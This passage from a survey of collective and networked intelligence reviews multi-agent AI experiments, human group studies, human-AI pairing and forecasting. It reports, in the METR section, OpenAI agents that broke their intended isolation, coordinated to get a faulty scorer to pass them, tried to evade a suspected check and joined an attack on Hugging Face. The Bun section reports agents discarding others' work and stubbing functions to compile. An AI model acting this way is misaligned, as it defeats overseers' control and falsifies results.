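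Claude Research scored about 1.9 times as high as one agent but used 3.75 times as many tokens, so its score per token was about half as high. Epoch AI accepts that many such improvements come from using more tokens, but argues that this is a real advantage of teams, because one agent could not have used so many tokens well. Models make more mistakes when very long texts contain many similar passages. A team can also give each of five subtasks its own context, while one agent working through them in order still has the text of the first four in its context when it reaches the last. The fair test would give a single agent 3.75 times its usual number of tokens and let it discard notes it no longer needs.

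Google's AI co-mathematician, a multi-agent system for mathematical research, scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in May 2026, ten points more than GPT-5.4 Pro. The lead could have come from the underlying model, a larger budget, better tools or cooperation between agents, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. A single model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher within about four months, though on the corrected version of the test.

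Almost all of these teams consist of models trained to work alone. Engineers then write instructions that give each copy a role. The instructions for Claude Research even specify how many agents to start for different kinds of question. Epoch AI expects laboratories to replace such instructions with training, in which groups of agents attempt tasks together and learn from the results when to divide the work, what to share and how to avoid overwriting one another's files. It compares the instructions to "let's think step by step", a phrase users had to add to their questions until training made it unnecessary. In August 2025, it expected major announcements about such training within a year or two.

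Training could remove much of the overhead seen in the experiments with prompted agents, such as sending needless messages and splitting up small tasks for no benefit. A developer could also reward agents for catching what other agents have missed. It is less clear whether training can make copies of one model fail on different problems. The same training effort might improve a single agent just as much, so the important comparison will be between a trained team and an equally well-trained single agent.

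### Speed, reliability and new ability

The clearest benefit of using more agents is speed. Anthropic reports that running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Searching many sources divides into parts that need little discussion between agents, and it avoids the sequential steps that limit the speedup under Amdahl's law. PlanCraft and long mathematical proofs require many steps to be done in order, so adding agents mostly increases the number of messages they exchange.

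Teams can also be more reliable if a member checks the work. Kim and colleagues found that factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in teams that checked one another's results, and by 31.4% in finance, where figures are easy to verify. Errors rose by 4.6% in teams whose members worked independently. The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold, but that figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, and the teams actually failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. It is unclear how much it matters that the checker is a separate agent, since agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment gained just as much from reviewing their own answers.

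There is little evidence that a team of agents can solve problems that one of its members could not solve alone with the same tools and unlimited time. Among the controlled experiments, the finance result comes closest to showing this, but an agent that covered too few sources might have needed only more time. Without abilities that its members lack, a network would have at most a short lead over its best member.

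The experiments are also much smaller than the networks in question. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, Bertalanič and Fortuna 30, and Wu and colleagues 32, far fewer than the tens of thousands of experts in the DeepMind definition. Bertalanič and Fortuna mention one earlier study with more than a thousand agents, in which the gains levelled off. No experiment described here gave a large team a project that would take human specialists months, the kind of project where division of labour should help most.

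## Experiments with human groups and with people aided by AI

Vinge's network included its users, and he thought that building on human minds was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He cited as a possible precedent a conjecture that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on crystals. In that conjecture the adjunct outlasted the crystal life, so the precedent also suggests that machines could outlast the people they were built to assist.

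The claim holds only if people who are linked together or aided by AI do better than the best person or program working alone. Psychologists have studied groups of people for decades, and since about 2020 researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI.

### A general factor in group performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the single underlying score, called the general factor, that accounts for as much as possible of the variation across all the tests. In individuals, the general factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation.

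In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed a text together. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and a wider range of tasks, ending with an architectural design problem.

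One factor explained 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor. A stricter method gave 31% and 35%. In the first study, a group's score on this factor had a correlation of 0.52 with its result at checkers.

The members' own intelligence only weakly predicted how well a group did. Across both studies, the group factor had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average score on an intelligence test and 0.19 with the best member's score, so these scores account for about 2% and 4% of the variation in the group factor. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking.

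The general factor means only that some groups are consistently better than others. It does not show that groups are better than their best members, since a factor of the same size could appear if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone. The results are still consistent with Vinge's suggestion of using computer networks to make human teams more effective than their members, partly by separating people's expertise from their egos. Woolley and colleagues also thought it would be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than an individual's, perhaps with better electronic tools.

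### The dispute over the factor

The largest test in the factor's favour is a meta-analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its score better than the members' skills or the make-up of the group. According to a Carnegie Mellon University press release, the group's way of working was about twice as important as individual skill.

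Critics doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some participants had made little effort, which would lower a group's scores on every task and so make the scores look related. In a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) argued that the critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support the low-effort explanation, though they agreed that the measures needed improvement.

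The pattern of replications is more troubling. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) identifies 19 separate samples, 12 of which involved Woolley or her co-authors. This group reproduced the factor in every attempt, while all attempts by independent researchers failed partly or completely. In three independent studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (2016) found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, compared with a few percent in the original research.

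Rowe and colleagues calculated an average correlation of 0.26 between the group factor and a group's performance on a separate task. The correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance was only 0.06, but that figure came from five samples. Earlier and larger meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.28, so the group factor may predict performance no better than ordinary intelligence tests do.

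The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which the factor appeared only on tasks with a clear route to one correct answer. Even some of the factor's supporters now prefer a more complicated model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed data from the 1,356 groups and found that the best-fitting model had separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning, with a general factor above them.

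For a computer network, it matters whether these results hold when people communicate only by text. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, one factor accounted for 49% of the variation in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that communicated only by text online. But an independent study that Blanchard and colleagues cite found no dominant factor in text-based groups. The safest conclusion is that a group's organisation affects its results. Nobody has shown that good organisation gives a group a general ability far beyond that of its members.

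### Chess with a human partner

In 1993, Vinge proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of a person and a computer. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he asked how a person could use that power "to get something even better".

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both players used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines seem to have removed his advantage.

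The best-known success for such teams came in 2005, in an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The chess supercomputer Hydra also lost to human-computer teams. Kasparov later attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at directing their machines, and concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a worse process.

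This is good evidence that people could still add something in 2005, but it does not isolate their contribution. The winners had several programs to compare, and a computer could perhaps have done the comparing. A clean test would match a program against the same program with a human partner, with equal hardware and time, over hundreds of games.

Without such a test, nobody can say exactly when people stopped helping. Programs have since become far stronger than any human player. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, top-level games now nearly always end in draws. One would expect this if people add almost nothing, but it doesn't prove it, because two nearly perfect players would probably draw too.

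As a program improves, a human partner who once helped it can start to make the team's play worse, even if the partner's own skill hasn't declined. Suppose a program chooses a bad move in 5% of positions, and its partner corrects half of those mistakes but also wrongly overrules 2% of the good moves. The partner repairs 2.5% of all moves and spoils 1.9%, so the team is better than the program alone. If the program improves until it errs in only 1% of positions, the same partner repairs 0.5% and spoils almost 2%, so the team is worse. To remain useful, the partner would have to become more selective as the program improves, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be the hardest to notice.

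### Pairs that do worse than their better member

Outside chess, many experiments have tested a person alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

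Human-AI pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures studied, most organisations would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

| Comparison with the better partner alone | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
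| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the last two rows. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

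If the errors of the person and the AI were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird-watchers therefore captured most of the possible gain, while the people judging reviews did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

Medical studies point to the same weakness. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examined four settings, including reading MRI scans and heart traces, in which doctors working with an AI did no better than the AI alone. In all four, the AI was better than the unaided doctors and corrected some of their mistakes, but the doctors did not correct enough of the AI's. In a fifth setting, an endoscopy task, each was good at correcting the other's mistakes, and together they did better than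 either alone.

People often follow bad advice and ignore good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they believed was an AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

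### Evidence from newer models

The 2024 analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because most of its experiments used older AI that classifies or predicts. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. On 26 October 2026, their data covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35).

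The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, since most experiments did not test the AI by itself. Without the outlying experiments it is smaller but still negative, at −0.20. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, an almost entirely new set of studies gave the same pattern as the old one, so it is hard to attribute the result to primitive AI.

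Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits Vinge's 1993 complaint that decision-support systems were too much like oracles. He wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Researchers have therefore mostly tested the arrangement that Vinge considered too narrow. Dividing the work is only correlated with better results, though, and the tasks that researchers chose to divide may have suited pairs anyway.

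Practice might help as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and found that when people learned whether their answers had been right, explanations from the AI were associated with better results than either partner achieved alone. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with worse results. The finding is tentative, but it makes sense that people cannot learn when to distrust an adviser if they never find out when it was wrong.

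Groups that mix people and AI have had their most encouraging results in creative work. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups made up of one AI model scored about 65 on average, groups that combined Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT 5.1 scored 73, and groups of people and AI scored 88. Adding people helped about three times as much as adding a second company's model. This suggests that people bring variety that is hard to get from AI alone, although scores varied widely within each condition and the models were not the best of 2026.

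This evidence supports a narrower version of Vinge's claim. While an AI is weaker than its user, the pair tends to do better than either alone, so people aided by AI should reach a given level before AI does by itself. Once the AI is clearly stronger, the pair tends to do worse than the AI alone unless they divide the work well. How long people can keep the lead depends on the kind of work. They have already lost it in choosing chess moves, but in 2026 they were still better than AI at judging open-ended research, so pairs should have most to gain there.

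### Forecasting crowds against AI

Forecasting tests a larger human network. On the website Metaculus, many people estimate the probability of the same event, and the site combines their estimates into one forecast. Nobody knows the outcome when they make their estimates, so an AI model cannot have learned it in training.

That advantage disappears when researchers test an AI on questions that are already settled. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of 11 analyses, gives this as a reason to doubt several claims that AI has matched human crowds. In one case, an AI had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, and the human crowd had 0.0952. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. But the AI's probabilities had been statistically corrected, and the crowd's had not. Without the correction, the AI scored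 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The search results that the AI reads can also include information from after the event.

AI has nearly caught up with professional forecasters in live tournaments. Metaculus headlined its results for the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". A year later, its professionals were only narrowly ahead in a tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 points and the top professionals 36, and predicted that they would be level in about six months. It also reported that some of the best human forecasters no longer felt confident of beating the bots.

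In 2026, an AI won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups for the first time. The cup pits top human forecasters against AI systems on about fifty questions, so a few surprising outcomes can decide the winner, and a single victory is weak evidence that AI is now better. On ForecastBench, another ongoing comparison, the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) still ranks first. According to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, several AI systems are now statistically level with the superforecasters. This comparison is also imperfect, because Lightning Rod sells AI forecasts and the panel last answered questions in 2024, on a different set from the one given to the AI systems.

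If a single AI is about as good as a crowd, combining their forecasts can improve on both. As with teams of agents, the gain depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts halves the error variance if ρ is 0, but cuts it by only 10% if ρ is 0.8.

The correlation also affects when a crowd stops being useful. If the errors are independent, a simple average beats the AI alone as long as the crowd's typical error is less than 73% larger than the AI's. With ρ at 0.8, that limit falls to 11%. Giving the AI more weight raises the limit to 25%, above which the best weight for the crowd is zero. High correlations are plausible, because people and AI read the same news. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about research, where both rely on the same literature and conventional assumptions. If AI keeps improving while ρ stays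 high, a combined forecast will beat the AI alone only for a short time.

### From small groups to large networks

Most of these experiments are tiny compared with the networks Vinge had in mind. In the studies that Rowe and colleagues reviewed, groups had two to six members and were usually tested for no more than an hour or two. Even the three-person groups that Woolley and colleagues kept for five hours did at most 15 person-hours of work. The DeepMind definition of superintelligence requires at least a hundred thousand years of expert labour, which is more than ten million times as much.

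Such experiments can show that adding a person to an AI does not always help, and can reveal mistakes that a large network would probably repeat, such as letting people overrule a better adviser. They are too short to measure what a group gains over months as its members specialise, learn whom to trust and build their own tools.

The usual experiment tests whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two working alone, so it requires a task that each can do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their 2024 analysis therefore excludes tasks that neither could do without the other. Those tasks would provide the strongest evidence that a network of people and machines has superhuman intelligence. An experiment could look for them by giving a mixed team a problem that neither specialists nor the best AI systems have been able to solve.

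## The record of large networks in use

Networks as large as the ones Vinge had in mind already exist, and people use them for jobs far too big for a laboratory experiment. But nobody built them to compare a network with a single mind, so it is often hard to tell how much the network itself contributes.

### The internet since 1993

Vinge thought the internet might lead to the Singularity before anything else did, and he expected its power to grow as connections, bandwidth, archives and computer speed increased. He compared it to the biologist Lynn Margulis's vision of the living world as a data processor, but a million times faster and with "millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)" as its parts.

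All four have since increased greatly. Roughly ten million people used the internet in 1993, and more than five billion do now. It has changed how people work and find things out, but it has not recognizably become a superhuman intelligence. Vinge wrote only that such an intelligence "may" come first, and his forecast runs to 2030, so this doesn't quite refute him. But it is strong evidence against the idea that connecting enough people and computers is sufficient to produce one.

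### Proposals for a global brain

Other writers worked out in more detail how the internet might become intelligent. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed a mechanism in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996). In a brain, connections between neurons that fire together tend to grow stronger. Heylighen and Bollen wanted the links between web pages to work in a similar way:

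- Each time a reader follows a link from page A to page B, the link becomes stronger and the site displays it more prominently.
- The site also strengthens the link in the opposite direction, from B to A.
- When readers go from A to B and then on to C, the site strengthens a direct link from A to C.

They tried these rules on a small network of common English nouns, in which volunteers kept choosing the word most closely related to the current one. The links gradually came to reflect sensible associations. They expected the same process, applied to the whole web, to organise human knowledge without an editor. Software could then answer vague questions by following the strongest links outward from the user's words. They thought people and computers would eventually form one thinking system, a global brain.

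The AI researcher Ben Goertzel relied more on AI programs to turn the internet into a mind. His company Webmind tried to build them, but it closed in 2001. In *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002), he described three phases: computers and networks first improve communication among people, then the internet becomes a coherent mind of its own, and finally people merge with that mind.

Some of what Heylighen and Bollen expected has happened. Search engines and recommendation systems learn from what billions of people click on, and language models answer vague questions. But companies design and run these systems, and a language model is a single machine that learned largely from text people put online for one another. So far, the internet has probably contributed more toward superhuman intelligence by supplying text to train single machines than by becoming intelligent itself.

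### What it would mean for a network to wake up

Vinge did not define what it would mean for a network to "wake up". It could mean becoming conscious, or becoming a problem-solver that pursues its own aims even as its members come and go. Vinge seems to have cared mostly about problem-solving. In his description of a future without a Singularity, nothing ever wakes up and "there would never be the intellectual runaway".

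In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel starts from the materialist view that consciousness depends entirely on how physical matter is organised. Most materialists would accept that an intelligent alien could be conscious even if its brain consisted of separate parts that exchanged signals. The United States also consists of separate parts, its citizens, who exchange huge amounts of information. As a whole, it monitors itself, responds to threats and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists have no good reason to count the alien as conscious but not the country. The argument applies less well to the internet, which has nothing like a government to act for the whole.

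The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch reach the opposite conclusion about groups in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015). They rely on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. When one system contains another, the theory allows only the more integrated one to be conscious. The neurons in one head affect one another far more than two people in conversation do, so each person is conscious and the pair is not. The same reasoning rules out a mind made of billions of internet users. The theory is controversial, and Koch had earlier speculated that the internet might be complex enough to have experiences.

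This dispute has little bearing on when superhuman intelligence will arrive, because the definition concerns performance. A chess program chooses moves that lead towards checkmate whether or not it experiences anything. A company can pursue profit for decades after its founders have left, and we can see this without settling whether it is conscious. We can tell whether a network has become a problem-solver by checking whether it sets goals, assigns work, corrects its mistakes and solves problems that its members cannot.

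### What networked people have produced

Networked people have produced things that no individual could. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Wikipedia and open-source software as examples. In 2008, the writer Clay Shirky estimated that Wikipedia represented about 100 million hours of human thought. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 50,000 years of full-time work, half the minimum expert labour in the DeepMind definition of superintelligence. The total must be much higher by now.

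But Wikipedia's contributors spread this effort over millions of articles, whereas DeepMind's experts all work on one problem. Wikipedia's rules also forbid original research, so its contributors summarise what other people have discovered. Open-source programmers do create new things. Thousands of them have written the Linux operating-system kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. But large companies have also written operating systems, so Linux shows that a loosely organised network can match a large organisation, not that it can far surpass one.

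The Polymath projects, in which mathematicians try to solve a research problem together online, come closer to a test of hard thinking. Timothy Gowers started the first one on his blog in 2009. Participants looked for a new proof of a theorem about patterns in high-dimensional grids, which mathematicians had proved only by indirect methods. After 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded.

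A later Polymath project studied the gaps between prime numbers. In 2013, Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The Polymath group reduced this number to 4,680 within months. James Maynard then reached 600 with a new method of his own, and the group built on his work to reach 246. The network quickly improved the results, but Zhang and Maynard supplied two of the most important ideas. Though this is only one case, it fits the suspicion that groups gain more in breadth and speed than in depth of insight.

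A chess game in 1999 offers a rare direct comparison between a large network and the best individual. Garry Kasparov played against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. The voters had a day for each move, expert advisers, a discussion forum and their own chess programs. The crowd played remarkably well, given that most of the voters were much weaker players than Kasparov, but he won in 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into a game.

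None of these achievements meets DeepMind's bar. Wikipedia and Linux do pass Good's lower one, but so did many organisations long before the internet.

### Two million agents on a social site

Since early 2026, researchers have also been able to study very large networks of AI agents. Moltbook is a social site where agents, rather than people, write posts, comment and vote. The agents browse, post and respond in a loop, and they can store memories between sessions. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied the site when it had about 2.6 million registered agents, to find out whether the agents adapt to one another as people in a community do.

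A language model converted each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The average meaning of a day's posts soon became almost constant, but individual posts remained very different. New phrases kept appearing as old ones disappeared. The site therefore did not become an echo chamber, which is a good sign that a network of agents can stay varied.

However, the agents hardly influenced one another. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by the same agent and compared the most and least popular ones. If the agent had learned from the votes, its next ten posts should have become more like the popular ones. They shifted that way no more than they did when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post had no measurable effect either. The commenter's next twenty posts were no closer to that post than to a random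 post from the same day.

No agent became a lasting leader. Each day, Li and colleagues mapped which agents had replied to which, and ranked agents highly if they received replies from other highly ranked agents. Only a handful stood out on any day, and the group changed from day to day. When the researchers asked on the site who was influential, the agents reached no consensus and often referred to accounts or posts that did not exist.

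These measurements track what agents write about and how they phrase it, not what they know. A chemist who comments on a physicist's article may learn something without switching to physics. The study is therefore good evidence that the agents did not form a community with shared habits, but weaker evidence that they could not solve problems together.

### Setting problems for the network

The Superminds Test, by some of the same researchers, examined problem-solving directly. The researchers placed their own agents on Moltbook, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post three kinds of task:

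- The hardest posts were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects.
- Others contained school arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts spread over several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while separate comments gave 40 games a year and 21 points a game.
- The easiest posts started a count and asked other agents to continue it.

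The network passes the test if its joint answer is better than what its best member produces alone. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that commonly run the site's agents, as stand-ins for the best member.

| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 replies were right |
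| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies continued the count correctly |

GPT-5.2 alone answered 7.0% of the expert-level questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%, compared with 0.14% for the network. Nearly all of this difference comes from posts that got no reply. On the 35 questions that got replies, the discussion as a whole was right on three, GPT-5.2 on five and Claude on seven. These numbers are too small to rank the network and the two models, and in another part of the study GPT-5.2 got only three of the same 35 questions right.

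The discussions were not much use as hints either. Li and colleagues removed the explicit answers and gave the remaining comments to nine models. Three models did better with the comments, one did the same and five did worse. This is unsurprising, since more than three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. Agents tended to praise a question or express interest in it instead of trying to answer it.

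Agents rarely attempted the arithmetic task, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted an answer were right. The agents could combine scattered facts when they tried, which suggests that ability was not the main problem. Engagement was similarly limited on the rest of the site. Popular posts attracted more agents, but nearly all of them replied only once.

The Moltbook test is strong evidence that capable agents do not become collectively intelligent just because millions of them can talk to one another. It does not show what they could do with a common task and a reason to work on it, because no agent had been told to answer the questions and none gained anything by doing so. A person who posted exam questions on a busy social site might not get many useful answers either.

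### A network that organised itself

OpenAI's agents formed such a network in July 2026, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of them found a way to leave messages for others, and one set up a message board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

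Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of faults in the benchmark, so they shared the goal of getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent joined and became an important coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Even so, it sent only about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, so other agents did much of the organising. Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and the network developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared work.

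At the peak, about 700 agents took part in a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents reached some milestones in their joint projects that none could have reached alone. One reason was that some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results others could use. A lone agent that fails this way has no second attempt in which to use what it has learned, so this advantage came from the number of agents rather than from deeper thinking.

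The network also failed to correct a basic mistake, even after its agents had sent seventy thousand messages. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark required. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and many spent the next few days trying to get around that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented it. The case illustrates why adding members to a network helps so little when they share the same false belief.

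METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their data was missing some of the network's activity. They also couldn't compare the network with a single agent working on the same problem with the same total computation, so their claim about milestones is a judgement rather than an experimental result.

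Still, this network came much closer than Moltbook to being a problem-solver with aims of its own. Its agents divided work, set priorities and continued as new agents joined. But their main aim came from the situation they were in, and activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended. The contrast with Moltbook suggests that a shared goal matters more than size, since these 1,200 agents had a common problem and organised themselves within days, while Moltbook's more than two million agents lacked one and did not. The models and software also differed, so the goal may not fully explain the difference.

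The episode also shows why the number of agents a company can run is a poor measure of its network. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents, about the number of experts in DeepMind's definition, but most of them worked separately, and only about 1,200 are known to have joined the board.

### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

Large groups of agents have also done useful work under human direction. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had 535,496 lines of code. The job took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with about 64 agents running at once at the peak. It went roughly as follows:

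1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code, and Claude wrote the conclusions up as a guide.
2. He tested the process on three of the 1,448 files.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth made the corrections.
4. Similar groups fixed about 16,000 errors that prevented the new code from compiling, and then worked through the failing tests.

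The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner thought an agent that had written the code would be biased towards accepting it. The reviewers caught serious faults that the compiler had missed, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

Two minutes into the full translation, some agents ran commands that hid or discarded other agents' unfinished work. Later, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders so that the program would compile. Sumner dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He monitored the work for most of the 11 days, so the network consisted of one person and many agents.

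The resulting program passed all of Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. Willison later found the names of 563 source files in the new language inside Anthropic's Claude program, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. Anthropic also reports that individual developers used similar methods to translate ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, in a month.

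Sumner put the cost of the model at about $165,000 and guessed that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Nobody did the work by hand for comparison, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. But even if his guess is several times too high, the agents were much faster than a small team of people.

It is harder to say how much faster the agents were than one agent would have been. They wrote about 690 million tokens. One agent writing 100 tokens a second without stopping would need 80 days to write that many, about seven times as long as the network took. A single agent might have needed fewer tokens, because it would not have had to repair damage done by other agents, but it might also have lost track of such a large project or missed faults that the separate reviewers caught. The Bun project is good evidence that a network can save time, but without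 a trial in which one agent does the same job, it is not good evidence that a network can do work beyond the ability of its members.

The work was also unusually well suited to a network. The agents could translate many files separately, the old program specified what the new one had to do, and the tests revealed many of the mistakes. Even by Sumner's estimate, the job amounted to three years of human labour. DeepMind's threshold is more than 30,000 times as much, and it covers problems that have no existing solution to translate.

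## Forecasts and expert surveys

No machine or network tested so far has come near DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence, so every date for its arrival is a forecast. People have published such forecasts since the 1960s, and some can now be checked.

### Dates from 1965 to 2001

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century was wrong. The passage that Vinge quoted describes what such a machine would do but gives no trend for estimating when it would arrive. Good's essay called for both a computer with a vast number of parts working in parallel and a theory of how the brain handles meaning. In 2000, the fastest computers had only about a hundredth of the speed Carlsmith considers enough to match a brain, and there was still no such theory.

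Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030 for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but he also wrote that it would arrive "during the next thirty years", which means by 2023. The 2023 date has passed, and four years of the range remain. His assumption about hardware held, but the software was missing.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to better machines. For example, programs that read printed text became good when ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions per second, and learned unusual typefaces once computers passed 100 million. He therefore treated his forecast of cheap hardware as a forecast of human-level AI.

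Moravec changed his predicted dates considerably. He recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a brain-sized computer in about ten years. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reports that in 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

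Hardware prices stayed close to his curve. Grace (2015) estimated that computing cost about three times as much as his 1997 graph implied, a small error for a trend that spans many orders of magnitude. He was further off about spending. He thought nobody would waste a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars on work that any human could do, so human-like AI would have to wait for computers that cost about $1,000. Colossus, by contrast, cost about $7 billion. He correctly predicted that large computers would train programs and smaller machines would run the copies, but underestimated what companies would pay for training.

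Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, has predicted human-level AI by 2029. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* gives 2045 as his date for the Singularity. He relied mainly on the falling price of computation, and expected detailed study of the brain to supply much of the software. The price of computation has kept falling so far, but today's leading models learned mostly from text. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

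The Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power* shows how such dates can be roughly calculated. It estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, five orders of magnitude more than a good personal computer of the time. If computers gain 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade at a constant price, they close the gap in 20 years, which put the date in the late 2020s. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by four years. Carlsmith's main range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, or 16 years.

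| Forecast | Date | Basis | Result so far |
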